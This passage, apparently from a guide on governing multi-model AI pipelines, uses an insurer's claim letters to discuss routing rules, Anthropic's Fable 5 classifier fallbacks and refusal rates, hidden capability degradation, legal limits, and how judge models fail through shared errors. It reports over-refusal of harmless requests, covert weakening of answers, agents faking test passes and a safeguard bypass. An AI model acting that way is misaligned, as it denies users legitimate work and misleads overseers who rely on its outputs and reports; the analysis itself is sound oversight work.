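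How long a supplier keeps the data matters as well as where it goes. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of all traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to test the model on its private questions under those terms, according to The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An insurer that had promised customers that no supplier would store their letters would also have had to exclude Fable 5, however well it performed. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that eligible business customers could use the model without retention, so the same rule might then have allowed it.

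Some rules reserve a task for one model or for a person because a mistake would do serious harm. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that this harm has little to do with the task's difficulty. A router may rate a legal or medical question as easy because it estimates difficulty without accounting for the harm from a wrong answer. A fixed rule also limits the damage when the router misclassifies a request.

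Finally, the policy layer should record which rule applied to each letter, which model the software requested and which model answered. The model that answers can differ from the one requested, as Fable 5's customers found.

### Averages that hide a failing group

The small model could meet an average quality target while failing every letter in Portuguese. Elbakoury and colleagues give a more dangerous example. A frontier model answers every request correctly, and a cheap model answers 99% of them correctly. The remaining 1% are all about one type of interaction between medications. Sending every request to the cheap model exactly meets a target of 99% of the frontier model's quality, but everyone who asks about that interaction gets a wrong answer.

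The insurer could have the same problem with letters that report a continuing danger, such as exposed wiring after a flood. If 100 letters a day report such a danger and the small model never marks them as urgent, its overall accuracy can still be 99%.

One remedy is a separate quality floor for each group:

E[*q*(π(*x*), *x*) | *x* in group *s*] ≥ *Q*ₛ for every group *s*.

If the floor for the dangerous letters is 99% and the frontier model always gets them right, at least 99 of the 100 have to go to that model, which costs the insurer an extra $1.43 a day.

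The insurer should also keep its overall floor, unless the group floors already guarantee it. If every group had a floor of 95% and the overall floor were 98%, the system could meet every group floor and still miss the overall one. A group can also have a high average despite failures within it. With a 99% average for dangerous letters, the system could still mishandle the one letter a day that reports a gas leak.

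The other remedy is a fixed assignment, which sends every letter in the group to a named model. A floor leaves the choice of model open, so a mid-priced model that reached 99% would satisfy it without any call to the frontier model. That flexibility is useful when the insurer cares only about results and can measure them, but measuring them takes a lot of letters. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 299 letters in a row right. The insurer could check that many dangerous letters in three days, but for a type of letter that arrives twice a week it would need almost three years. A fixed assignment makes more sense for such rare groups.

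Adding a penalty for poor quality to a model's price is less reliable than either remedy. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the quality floor is 0.950, and the cheap model scores 0.949 while the frontier model scores 0.950. A penalty of $2 per unit of shortfall raises the cheap model's effective price from 0.06 cents to 0.26 cents. That is still far below the frontier model's 1.5 cents, so the router keeps choosing the cheap model even though it misses the floor. The penalty would have to exceed $14.40 per unit to change the choice.

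Both remedies require software to recognise the group before the router chooses a model. A search for the word "gas" will miss a customer who complains of a smell of rotten eggs. The insurer can afford to use broad criteria, because each harmless letter it sends to the frontier model by mistake costs only 1.44 cents extra. If missing a dangerous letter cost $5,000, the insurer could send nearly 350,000 harmless ones to the frontier model for the same money.

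### How Claude Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 are also broad, but they move requests in the opposite direction, from a stronger model to a weaker one. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because it is so capable at hacking and biology. The public version has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and stop the main model from answering if they detect a forbidden subject.

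Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists what the classifiers look for:

- offensive hacking techniques, such as building malware
- biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, including virology, toxicology and drug design
- attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them

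At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 took over the flagged requests. Anthropic later moved biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5 and kept Opus 4.8 for hacking requests. In Anthropic's own applications, users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

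The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A claim letter about a chemical spill might therefore trigger one even though the insurer's own instructions are harmless.

Anthropic uses similar rules for its next tier of models. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged biology and AI-development requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. Distillation attempts are blocked.

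When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 from a customer's own software, the customer by default gets a refusal with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Customers can have Anthropic's servers retry the request on Opus, or write the retry themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no setting turns on the fallback for a whole account, so every request has to include it, and developers easily forget it in features such as retry buttons. If several agents work on a job, only the one that received the refusal moves to Opus.

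Many companies' logs will then name the wrong model. If the insurer's software records the model it requested rather than the one that answered, every answer from Opus will count towards Fable 5's accuracy. A response normally contains a marker where the switch happened, but not when an earlier switch has moved the conversation to Opus. Bricken and colleagues recommend reading the usage record, which lists each model that attempted the request.

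This gives the insurer a second policy layer, run by its supplier, beneath its own. The insurer can pay for the strongest model and still get an answer from another. It should therefore test and approve Opus before turning on the fallback, or have a person handle the letters the first model refuses.

### What changed over the summer

Anthropic changed these rules several times between June and September 2026.

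| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with visible switching for hacking, biology and distillation, and hidden limits on help with frontier AI development |
| 10–11 June | Anthropic replaces the hidden limits with visible switching |
| 1 July | A stricter hacking classifier takes effect |
| 6 August | A narrower biology classifier takes effect in Anthropic's applications and on its own developer platform |
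| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but may not write programs that exploit them |

The July change came when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a government order had interrupted it. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

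For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt ordinary uses of biology, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. Requests in virology and molecular design still went to Opus.

### How often the switch happens

Published rates differ enormously because they count different things.

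| Rate | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | User sessions with at least one fallback, around launch | Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks that fell back in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
| About 35% | Tasks the model refused in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions the model refused in tests by Vals AI | *Claude's Benchmark Problems* |
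| About 60% fewer | Interventions by the hacking safeguards per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from September | Anthropic |

If each session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged them independently, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean only about 0.26% of requests. But flags aren't independent, since they cluster in conversations about biology or security. A virology laboratory might have nearly all of its requests flagged, and a company whose staff never discuss either subject might have almost none. The insurer can learn its own rate only by testing a sample of its letters.

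The 85% and 60% reductions have no published starting rate, so readers can't convert them into numbers of requests. Anthropic first applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, and later to false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. It has applied the 60% figure both to false alarms and to interventions per session. A specialist whose work still falls within the forbidden subjects may notice no improvement.

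Vals AI's results show that an overall score can hide a large effect of refusals on science questions. With fallback to Opus, Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the Vals Index. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell only to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th.

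Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

### False alarms and hidden limits

The day after Fable 5 launched, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got an answer from a weaker model. The question worked normally a day later, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

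Anthropic expected false alarms and chose to accept them. It calls the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block a "safety margin", and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wider margin, a user who gets past the classifier will usually get answers only to requests inside the margin. Beneficial and dangerous biology can also look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

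This is a reasonable trade if the danger is as great as Anthropic believes. It mostly burdens a group that Anthropic identified in advance. Biologists at least knew they were getting a weaker model, while people working on frontier AI initially did not.

According to the original system card, the document describing Fable 5's safety tests, the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records that Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. Users would still get an answer from Fable 5 but would not be told it was worse. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

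Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected strongly in the Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepting that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters but calling the hidden one the damaging part. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued instead that the rule would increase Anthropic's lead, because the company could still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the help its competitors received (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

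Anthropic had the rule because it thought Claude might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) adds that Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that the developers most willing to break those terms would gain most if Anthropic didn't enforce them.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that it hid the rule because users who can see a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to block more requests, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users. Anthropic nevertheless apologised within two days, called hiding the rule "the wrong tradeoff", and began sending flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8.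 It warned that this might cause more false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Hidden degradation is especially harmful in a governed system, even though the argument about probing is plausible. After a refusal, the software can try another model or call a person. But a deliberately weakened answer is still labelled as Fable 5's and may pass every check, and the company will then blame its own prompts or draw false conclusions about the model. The insurer would probably never have triggered this rule. But if a supplier may weaken answers without notice, its customers can't be sure what any disappointing test result means, so a contract should require the supplier to disclose every such change.

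### Legal and official limits

Laws rarely name a model that a company must use. They usually restrict the choice indirectly, through duties about data, oversight and records.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list doesn't include property damage claims, such as those for kitchen floors, so the insurer's letters probably fall outside these duties.

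The Act could still affect the same company's router. Under Article 25, a company takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk use or makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Such modifications can include a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance. A life insurer that wants to switch models freely should therefore have the assessment cover every model its router may choose. The high-risk duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses in Annex III, so companies need to check which date is in force.

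The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to send personal data outside the European Economic Area only on certain grounds, such as an official finding that the destination protects data adequately. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a large claim would probably count as such a decision, which is a good reason to leave refusals to a person.

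In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and apply the same principles to products from outside suppliers. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. In a bank's governed system, the new guidance therefore wouldn't apply to the language models, but it might well apply to a router that uses an ordinary statistical classifier to choose between them.

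Governments can also restrict particular models. In June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend it for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality.

Chinese models may face restrictions next. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

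That recommendation is not yet binding, but it could affect small specialised models more than frontier ones, because a company can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and forget where it came from. If Congress adopted the proposal, a company with federal contracts would need to know the origin of every specialist its router can call, so the list of approved models should record what each one was trained from.

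## Checking an output before anything uses it

The rules and the router determine which model answers a letter, but any model can get the answer wrong. For the letter about the burst hose, the acceptance check was a few lines of code. Other outputs need more checking, and some checks are much weaker than they look.

### Two ways a check can fail

A check can release a wrong record or reject a right one. Suppose the small model handles 9,500 letters a day and gets 4% of them wrong, producing 380 wrong records and 9,120 right ones. A check that catches 90% of the wrong records stops 342 and releases 38. If it also rejects 5% of the right ones, it stops another 456. The insurer then releases 8,702 records and escalates the other 798 letters to the frontier model at 1.5 cents each.

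In general, if the model's error rate is *e*, the check catches a share *d* of the wrong records and rejects a share *f* of the right ones, the error rate among released records is

*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

| Check | Released | Wrong among them | Escalated | Daily bill, without the check's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 380 (4%) | 0 | $13.20 |
| Catches 90% | 8,702 | 38 (0.44%) | 798 | $25.17 |
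| Catches 50% | 8,854 | 190 (2.1%) | 646 | $22.89 |

More than half of the 798 escalated letters already had a correct record. Correct records outnumber wrong ones 24 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate flags more correct records than wrong ones. Escalation is still cheap, at 3.5 cents for each wrong record stopped.

A check's overall accuracy is a bad guide to its value. The check that catches 90% of errors makes the correct decision on 94.8% of the records, which is lower than the 96% for a check that accepts everything and so catches no errors.

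A better measure is "verifier gain", which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines as the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The gain is 3.6 percentage points for the check that catches 90% of wrong answers, 1.9 for the one that catches half and zero for the one that accepts everything.

### Checks that run as code

Formal proof is the strongest check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent example, Levent Alpöge's formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Nobody has to trust the author of a proof checked this way, even if a model wrote it. But the check doesn't show that the theorem is the one people meant to prove, so a person still has to read the statement. The insurer can't check claim letters this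 way because they contain no theorems, but it could commission a proof that its payment code never exceeds a policy limit. That would take specialist work and wouldn't show whether a claim was genuine.

Exact recomputation is nearly as strong and takes very little compute. If the model reports $1,450 for flooring, $350 for fitting and a total of $1,800, code can add the two amounts to check the total. This catches any mistake in the addition, but not a misread amount. Recomputation is most useful where an answer is much easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku needs only 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, while finding the solution can take a long search.

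Testing means running an output on cases with known results, so it suits programs better than letters. If the frontier model writes a program to import repair estimates from a new supplier, the insurer can run the program on 200 old estimates with known totals. Tests miss whatever their writers didn't think of, and Bun's new version had 19 faults after passing more than a million checks. A model that can see the expected results can also fake a pass, as Mane's agents did, so the insurer should hide some test cases from it. The main drawback of tests is the time it takes to write them.

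Format and range rules check that a date is a date and that an amount is positive and below the policy limit. They take almost no computation, and they catch malformed and impossible values but not wrong values that are plausible. If the software turns 4 March into 3 April, a rule that the damage can't be dated after the letter arrived will catch the error in a letter received on 10 March, but not in one received in May. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the example of a model that pulls the wrong account number from a financial filing. The number has the right format, so nothing later in the system flags it.

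The last cheap check compares the output with its source. The insurer could have the model copy out the sentence behind each fact, then have code confirm that the sentence is in the letter and contains the value. At 60 extra tokens a letter, this would cost about 70 cents a day. It catches invented values but not misunderstood ones, so a price quote the customer rejected could still pass as the amount claimed. However, anyone reviewing a fact would only have to read one sentence instead of the whole letter.

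### Judge models

Judge models have performed poorly when tested on checking whether outputs comply with laws and company policies.

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a laptop. They judged 49 cases on criteria such as data privacy and transparency, answering four yes-or-no questions about each. The best, Microsoft's phi4-mini, agreed with the reference answers 69.1% of the time, averaged over three orderings of the questions. Mistral 7B agreed 51.5% of the time, little better than chance.

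Changing the order of the questions lowered phi4-mini's agreement on data privacy by 25 percentage points. Some judges also described a violation in their written reason and then marked the response compliant. Mistral 7B's reasons nearly always matched its verdicts, but about half of those verdicts were wrong, so a well-argued explanation is weak evidence that a small judge's verdict is correct.

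With about ten cases per criterion, these percentages are very rough. Dussert puts the true margin of error for a single criterion at close to 30 points either way. Showing the judges five annotated examples per criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of the four models. An insurer with thousands of reviewed letters could fine-tune a judge on them.

Larger judges have trouble with policies as well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring AI agents on tau2-bench, a test built from simulated customer-service conversations. On policy compliance, the evaluators' weighted agreement with human labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, below the 0.688 that calling every case compliant would have scored. Giving the strongest judge the policy document lowered its agreement to 0.460.

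The human annotators in that study agreed only 65% to 74% of the time, so the question itself was part of the difficulty. Their labels converged after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. The paper recommends turning each clause of a policy into a condition that code can check against individual events, and separating out the clauses that need interpretation. For the insurer's acknowledgements, code could reject any draft that contains a dollar amount or the phrase "we will cover", and a judge could then assess only the tone.

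Judges may still be good enough for comparing models. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), five judges rescored nine models' responses to 300 cases that combined several company policies. One judge put the error rate at 33% and another at 70%, yet they ranked the nine models in much the same order. The insurer could use such a judge to choose between two small models, but it couldn't rely on one to estimate how many wrong letters go out each day.

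### Human review

People can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. A claims handler reading about a damaged boiler may stop at a passing mention of headaches and suspect carbon monoxide. But handlers are by far the most expensive check. At two minutes a letter, checking just the 798 letters escalated each day would take nearly 27 hours, the work of between three and four full-time staff.

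People are not a perfect standard either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used essays by language learners that several people had graded. An individual grader's level exactly matched the rounded average of the others only 51.4% of the time. Extracting a date is much less subjective than grading an essay, but handlers will disagree about some letters, such as those about a slow leak.

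Handlers are more useful for checking doubtful cases and random samples of the released records. If 0.44% of those records are wrong, a daily sample of 100 will contain about 13 errors in a month. The insurer could notice a large change in the error rate this way, but far too slowly to catch a one-day rise in errors. The sample also gives the insurer the confirmed answers it needs to decide how confident a model must be before its output is accepted.

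### Setting the threshold from labelled data

Under selective acceptance, the system uses an output only if its confidence score is above a threshold. The insurer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and uses labelled examples to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted outputs stays below α. Everything else goes to a stronger model or a person.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for judge models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. The same procedure can set a threshold for the small model's records:

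1. Handlers confirm the facts in a random sample of letters, and the small model produces a record and a confidence score for each.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, software counts the accepted records, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*.
3. It calculates *R*⁺, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing so few errors.
4. If *R*⁺ is no higher than α, the software lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

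*R*⁺ is the largest *R* for which

P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ δ,

where Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of errors in *n* records if each is wrong with probability *R*, and δ is the chance of failure the insurer will tolerate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted records is then at most α.

Suppose the insurer sets α at 1% and δ at 10%. If a threshold accepts 1,000 of the labelled records, it passes with five wrong (*R*⁺ is about 0.93%) and fails with six (about 1.05%). The observed error rate therefore has to be at most about half the target, to allow for a lucky sample. Confirming 1,000 letters at two minutes each would take about 33 hours.

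Skipping the margin is risky. Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and aimed for 85% agreement with people. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone, with no margin, met the target in 54% of the splits. Their method, a cascade of three judges ending in GPT-4, met it in 91%, but gave a verdict on only 63% of the comparisons. Newer judges should answer more of them, and the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is used.

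The method needs a confidence score that separates good answers from bad ones. Models tended to be overconfident when asked how sure they were. Jung and colleagues instead had each judge imitate several human annotators, given examples of each one's choices, and used the agreement among the imitations as the confidence score. This halved GPT-4's calibration error. Five imitations cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. A single imitation cost about two-thirds as much as asking GPT-4, still met the target in 90% of the splits, and gave a verdict on nearly as many comparisons.

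Later work applies the idea to verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", which are closer to what the insurer needs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) similarly sets its threshold from human labels, and adds retrieval as an alternative to leaving an uncertain case undecided.

Certifying a low error rate takes many labelled examples. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates that a 10% target, with ten candidate thresholds and δ at 10%, requires at least 44 accepted examples. The same arithmetic gives 459 for a 1% target and 919 for 0.5%. These minimums are enough only if every accepted example is correct.

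### What a threshold can't guarantee

A threshold can't make a weak model accurate, so the insurer may have to withhold a lot of its output. If the model's overall error rate is μ, the share it must withhold is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α),

however good the confidence score is. Kotte gives the example of extracting names from news text, where a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%. To get that down to 10%, any method would have to withhold at least 15.6% of the outputs. For the insurer, reaching 0.44% from 4% means withholding at least 340 of the 9,500 records. The check that catches 90% of errors withholds 798, so a better confidence score could save up to 458 escalations a day, worth about $7.

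The guarantee also covers only letters like those in the labelled sample. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, where the model's error rate was above the target, and the accepted outputs exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases. Jung and colleagues had more success with a milder change, in which the judges assessed answers from chatbots that were not in the labelled data. The change in letters during the week after a hailstorm is probably closer to the one Kotte tested.

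Even a change in the mix of familiar letters can invalidate the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), the error rate under a single threshold exceeded its limit in 15% to 47% of trials once the questions shifted towards harder ones. Separate thresholds for easy and hard questions kept each group's errors under control. The insurer could set separate thresholds for short letters, long letters and disputes, but each group needs its own labelled sample. Each threshold can also fail, so with three independent groups and δ at 10%, the chance that at least one group misses its target can be as high as 27%.

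A cascade accepts outputs at more than one stage. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that earlier guarantees don't show how checks on individual stages combine into a guarantee for the whole cascade. The insurer should therefore also measure errors across all the outputs it releases, whichever model produced them.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

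A judge that misreads the same letters as the small model will miss many of the small model's errors. If it catches 50% of them instead of 90%, the number of wrong records released rises from 38 to 190. The insurer might not notice, because the judge would escalate fewer letters and the bill would fall by more than $2.

Language models share errors more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On a second set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so not all of this agreement comes from similar training. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed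 on more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The insurer would run the same risk if its frontier model judged the small one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

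κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

In the simplest version, *c*_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that each get 96% of letters right would match on 92.3% by chance. If they actually match on 96%, κ is about 0.48. Each model is then wrong alone on 2% of the letters and both are wrong on another 2%, so the second model also gets wrong half of the letters that the small model gets wrong.

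Goel and colleagues' full measure also includes which wrong answer each model gives and with what probability. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

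Adding judges helps less than it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task resembles asking whether a letter supports a record. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is roughly

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so nine judges carried about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could carry more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of that quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so a panel would probably do better on dates and amounts.

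Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with a newer kind of judge. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, which makes it very cheap. They compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgements. The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. But when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A cascade from a decision model to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels, since graders can follow conventions that no judge was told about.

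Choosing a judge from a different family helps. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when it checked those of another family. Mathematical and logical tasks benefited most. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even when the source was hidden.

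The insurer can measure its own judge's catch rate by running the judge on records that handlers have found to be wrong. At a 4% error rate, handlers would have to review about 2,500 records to find 100 wrong ones. If the judge caught 90 of those, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. Inserting false dates into correct records would be quicker but would probably overstate the catch rate, because invented errors tend to be more obvious than real ones. A database lookup has the advantage of not sharing a language model's misreadings.

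### Checking the frontier model

With the check that catches 90% of errors, the frontier model handles 1,298 letters a day, 500 sent by the router and 798 escalated by the check. If it gets 99% of them right, it adds 13 wrong records to the small model's 38. But these letters are harder than average, so its accuracy may be lower. If it gets only 95% right, it adds 65 wrong records, which is most of the wrong records in the system.

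*Humanity's First Exam* shows that frontier models still make elementary mistakes. The benchmark has 544 questions on simple skills, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

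These figures are a poor guide to how often a frontier model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. They show that a model can succeed on one version of an easy task and fail on the next, so a good result on last month's letters doesn't remove the need to check today's. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, so the insurer should be especially careful with photographs of damage.

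A strong model's errors can also be harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers. Weak writers often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject, while stronger writers did so less often. A judge that catches 90% of the small model's errors may therefore catch far fewer of the frontier model's. For injuries and large claims, the insurer would do better to have a person check the frontier model's records.

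### When checking costs as much as the work

Checking is cheap when the checker doesn't have to repeat the work. Without a lookup, a judge usually has to reread the whole letter to check an extracted date. The table shows the daily cost of checking 9,500 records, assuming that a judge reads each letter and its output (about 1,000 tokens per record) and that reviewers cost $30 an hour.

| Checker | Daily cost |
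|---|---|
| Code | Almost nothing |
| Decision model, at Jev's price | $0.40 |
| Small model, 20-token verdict | $2.13 |
| Frontier model, 20-token verdict | $53.20 |
| Frontier model, 333 tokens of reasoning and verdict | $142.50 |
| Person, two minutes a letter | $9,500 |

At 333 tokens, the frontier judge costs as much as having the frontier model write the records itself. The insurer stops saving money at about 270 tokens, because it also pays for the small model, the router and the escalations. Having the judge reason at length about every letter would therefore cost more than using the frontier model alone.

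If checking means reading the letter again, the insurer could have a second small model from another family extract the facts independently, for $5.70 a day. Code could then compare the two records for free, and if they differed, the letter would go to the frontier model. The check would miss only the errors that both models make in the same way, but the research on shared errors suggests these could be a large fraction of the errors.

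Human review of every released record is worthwhile only if errors are common or expensive. Suppose a wrong record costs the insurer $50 on average, and a reviewer catches every error at $1 a letter. Review then saves money if more than 2% of released records are wrong. It would lose money after the check that catches 90% of errors and break even after the one that catches half.

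## Limiting what an accepted output can change

Even with the check that catches 90% of errors, the small model puts 38 wrong records a day into the insurer's files. The insurer can't pick out those 38, but it can limit what each of them does. Suppose it now lets software pay small claims automatically, but no letter can trigger more than $200 in payments without a person's approval. The insurer can then lose at most 38 × $200, or $7,600, a day from wrong payments on those records.

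The real loss should be much lower than $7,600, because a wrong date may not change the payment, and paying $180 instead of $150 loses only $30. But the $7,600 excludes the frontier model's errors, and its 13 to 65 wrong records a day would raise the maximum loss to between $10,200 and $20,600. The 38 wrong records also include only misreadings, not dishonest letters that the model reads correctly. If a faulty update made every record wrong, the system could pay out $2 million in a day without breaking the $200 rule.

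### Separating the proposal from the effect

Like any rule held in code, the $200 limit works only if every payment goes through it. The insurer can ensure this by treating model output as a proposal, as the Arbiter-K prototype does, and having separate code carry it out or refuse it. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, describes a programming language built on this separation, which McCann's company, Mashin, develops. Programs in the language can calculate anything, but they have no command for acting on the outside world. They can only produce an "intent", a short record of a proposed action, its target and its details. For the insurer, a payment would go like this:

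1. The software turns the small model's record into a proposal to pay $180 to a particular policyholder for a particular claim.
2. A separate program compares the proposal with the rules and with recorded facts, such as what the insurer has already paid on the policy. It returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate".
3. The program writes the decision to a log. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later changes.
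4. If the decision is "allow", the code that holds the payment credentials pays the money. If it is "escalate", the proposal waits for a person.

McCann favours judging proposals instead of programs because Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stay within a refund limit. But deciding whether one proposed refund exceeds $200 takes a single comparison. This is a mathematical reason to separate the governor from the governed, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

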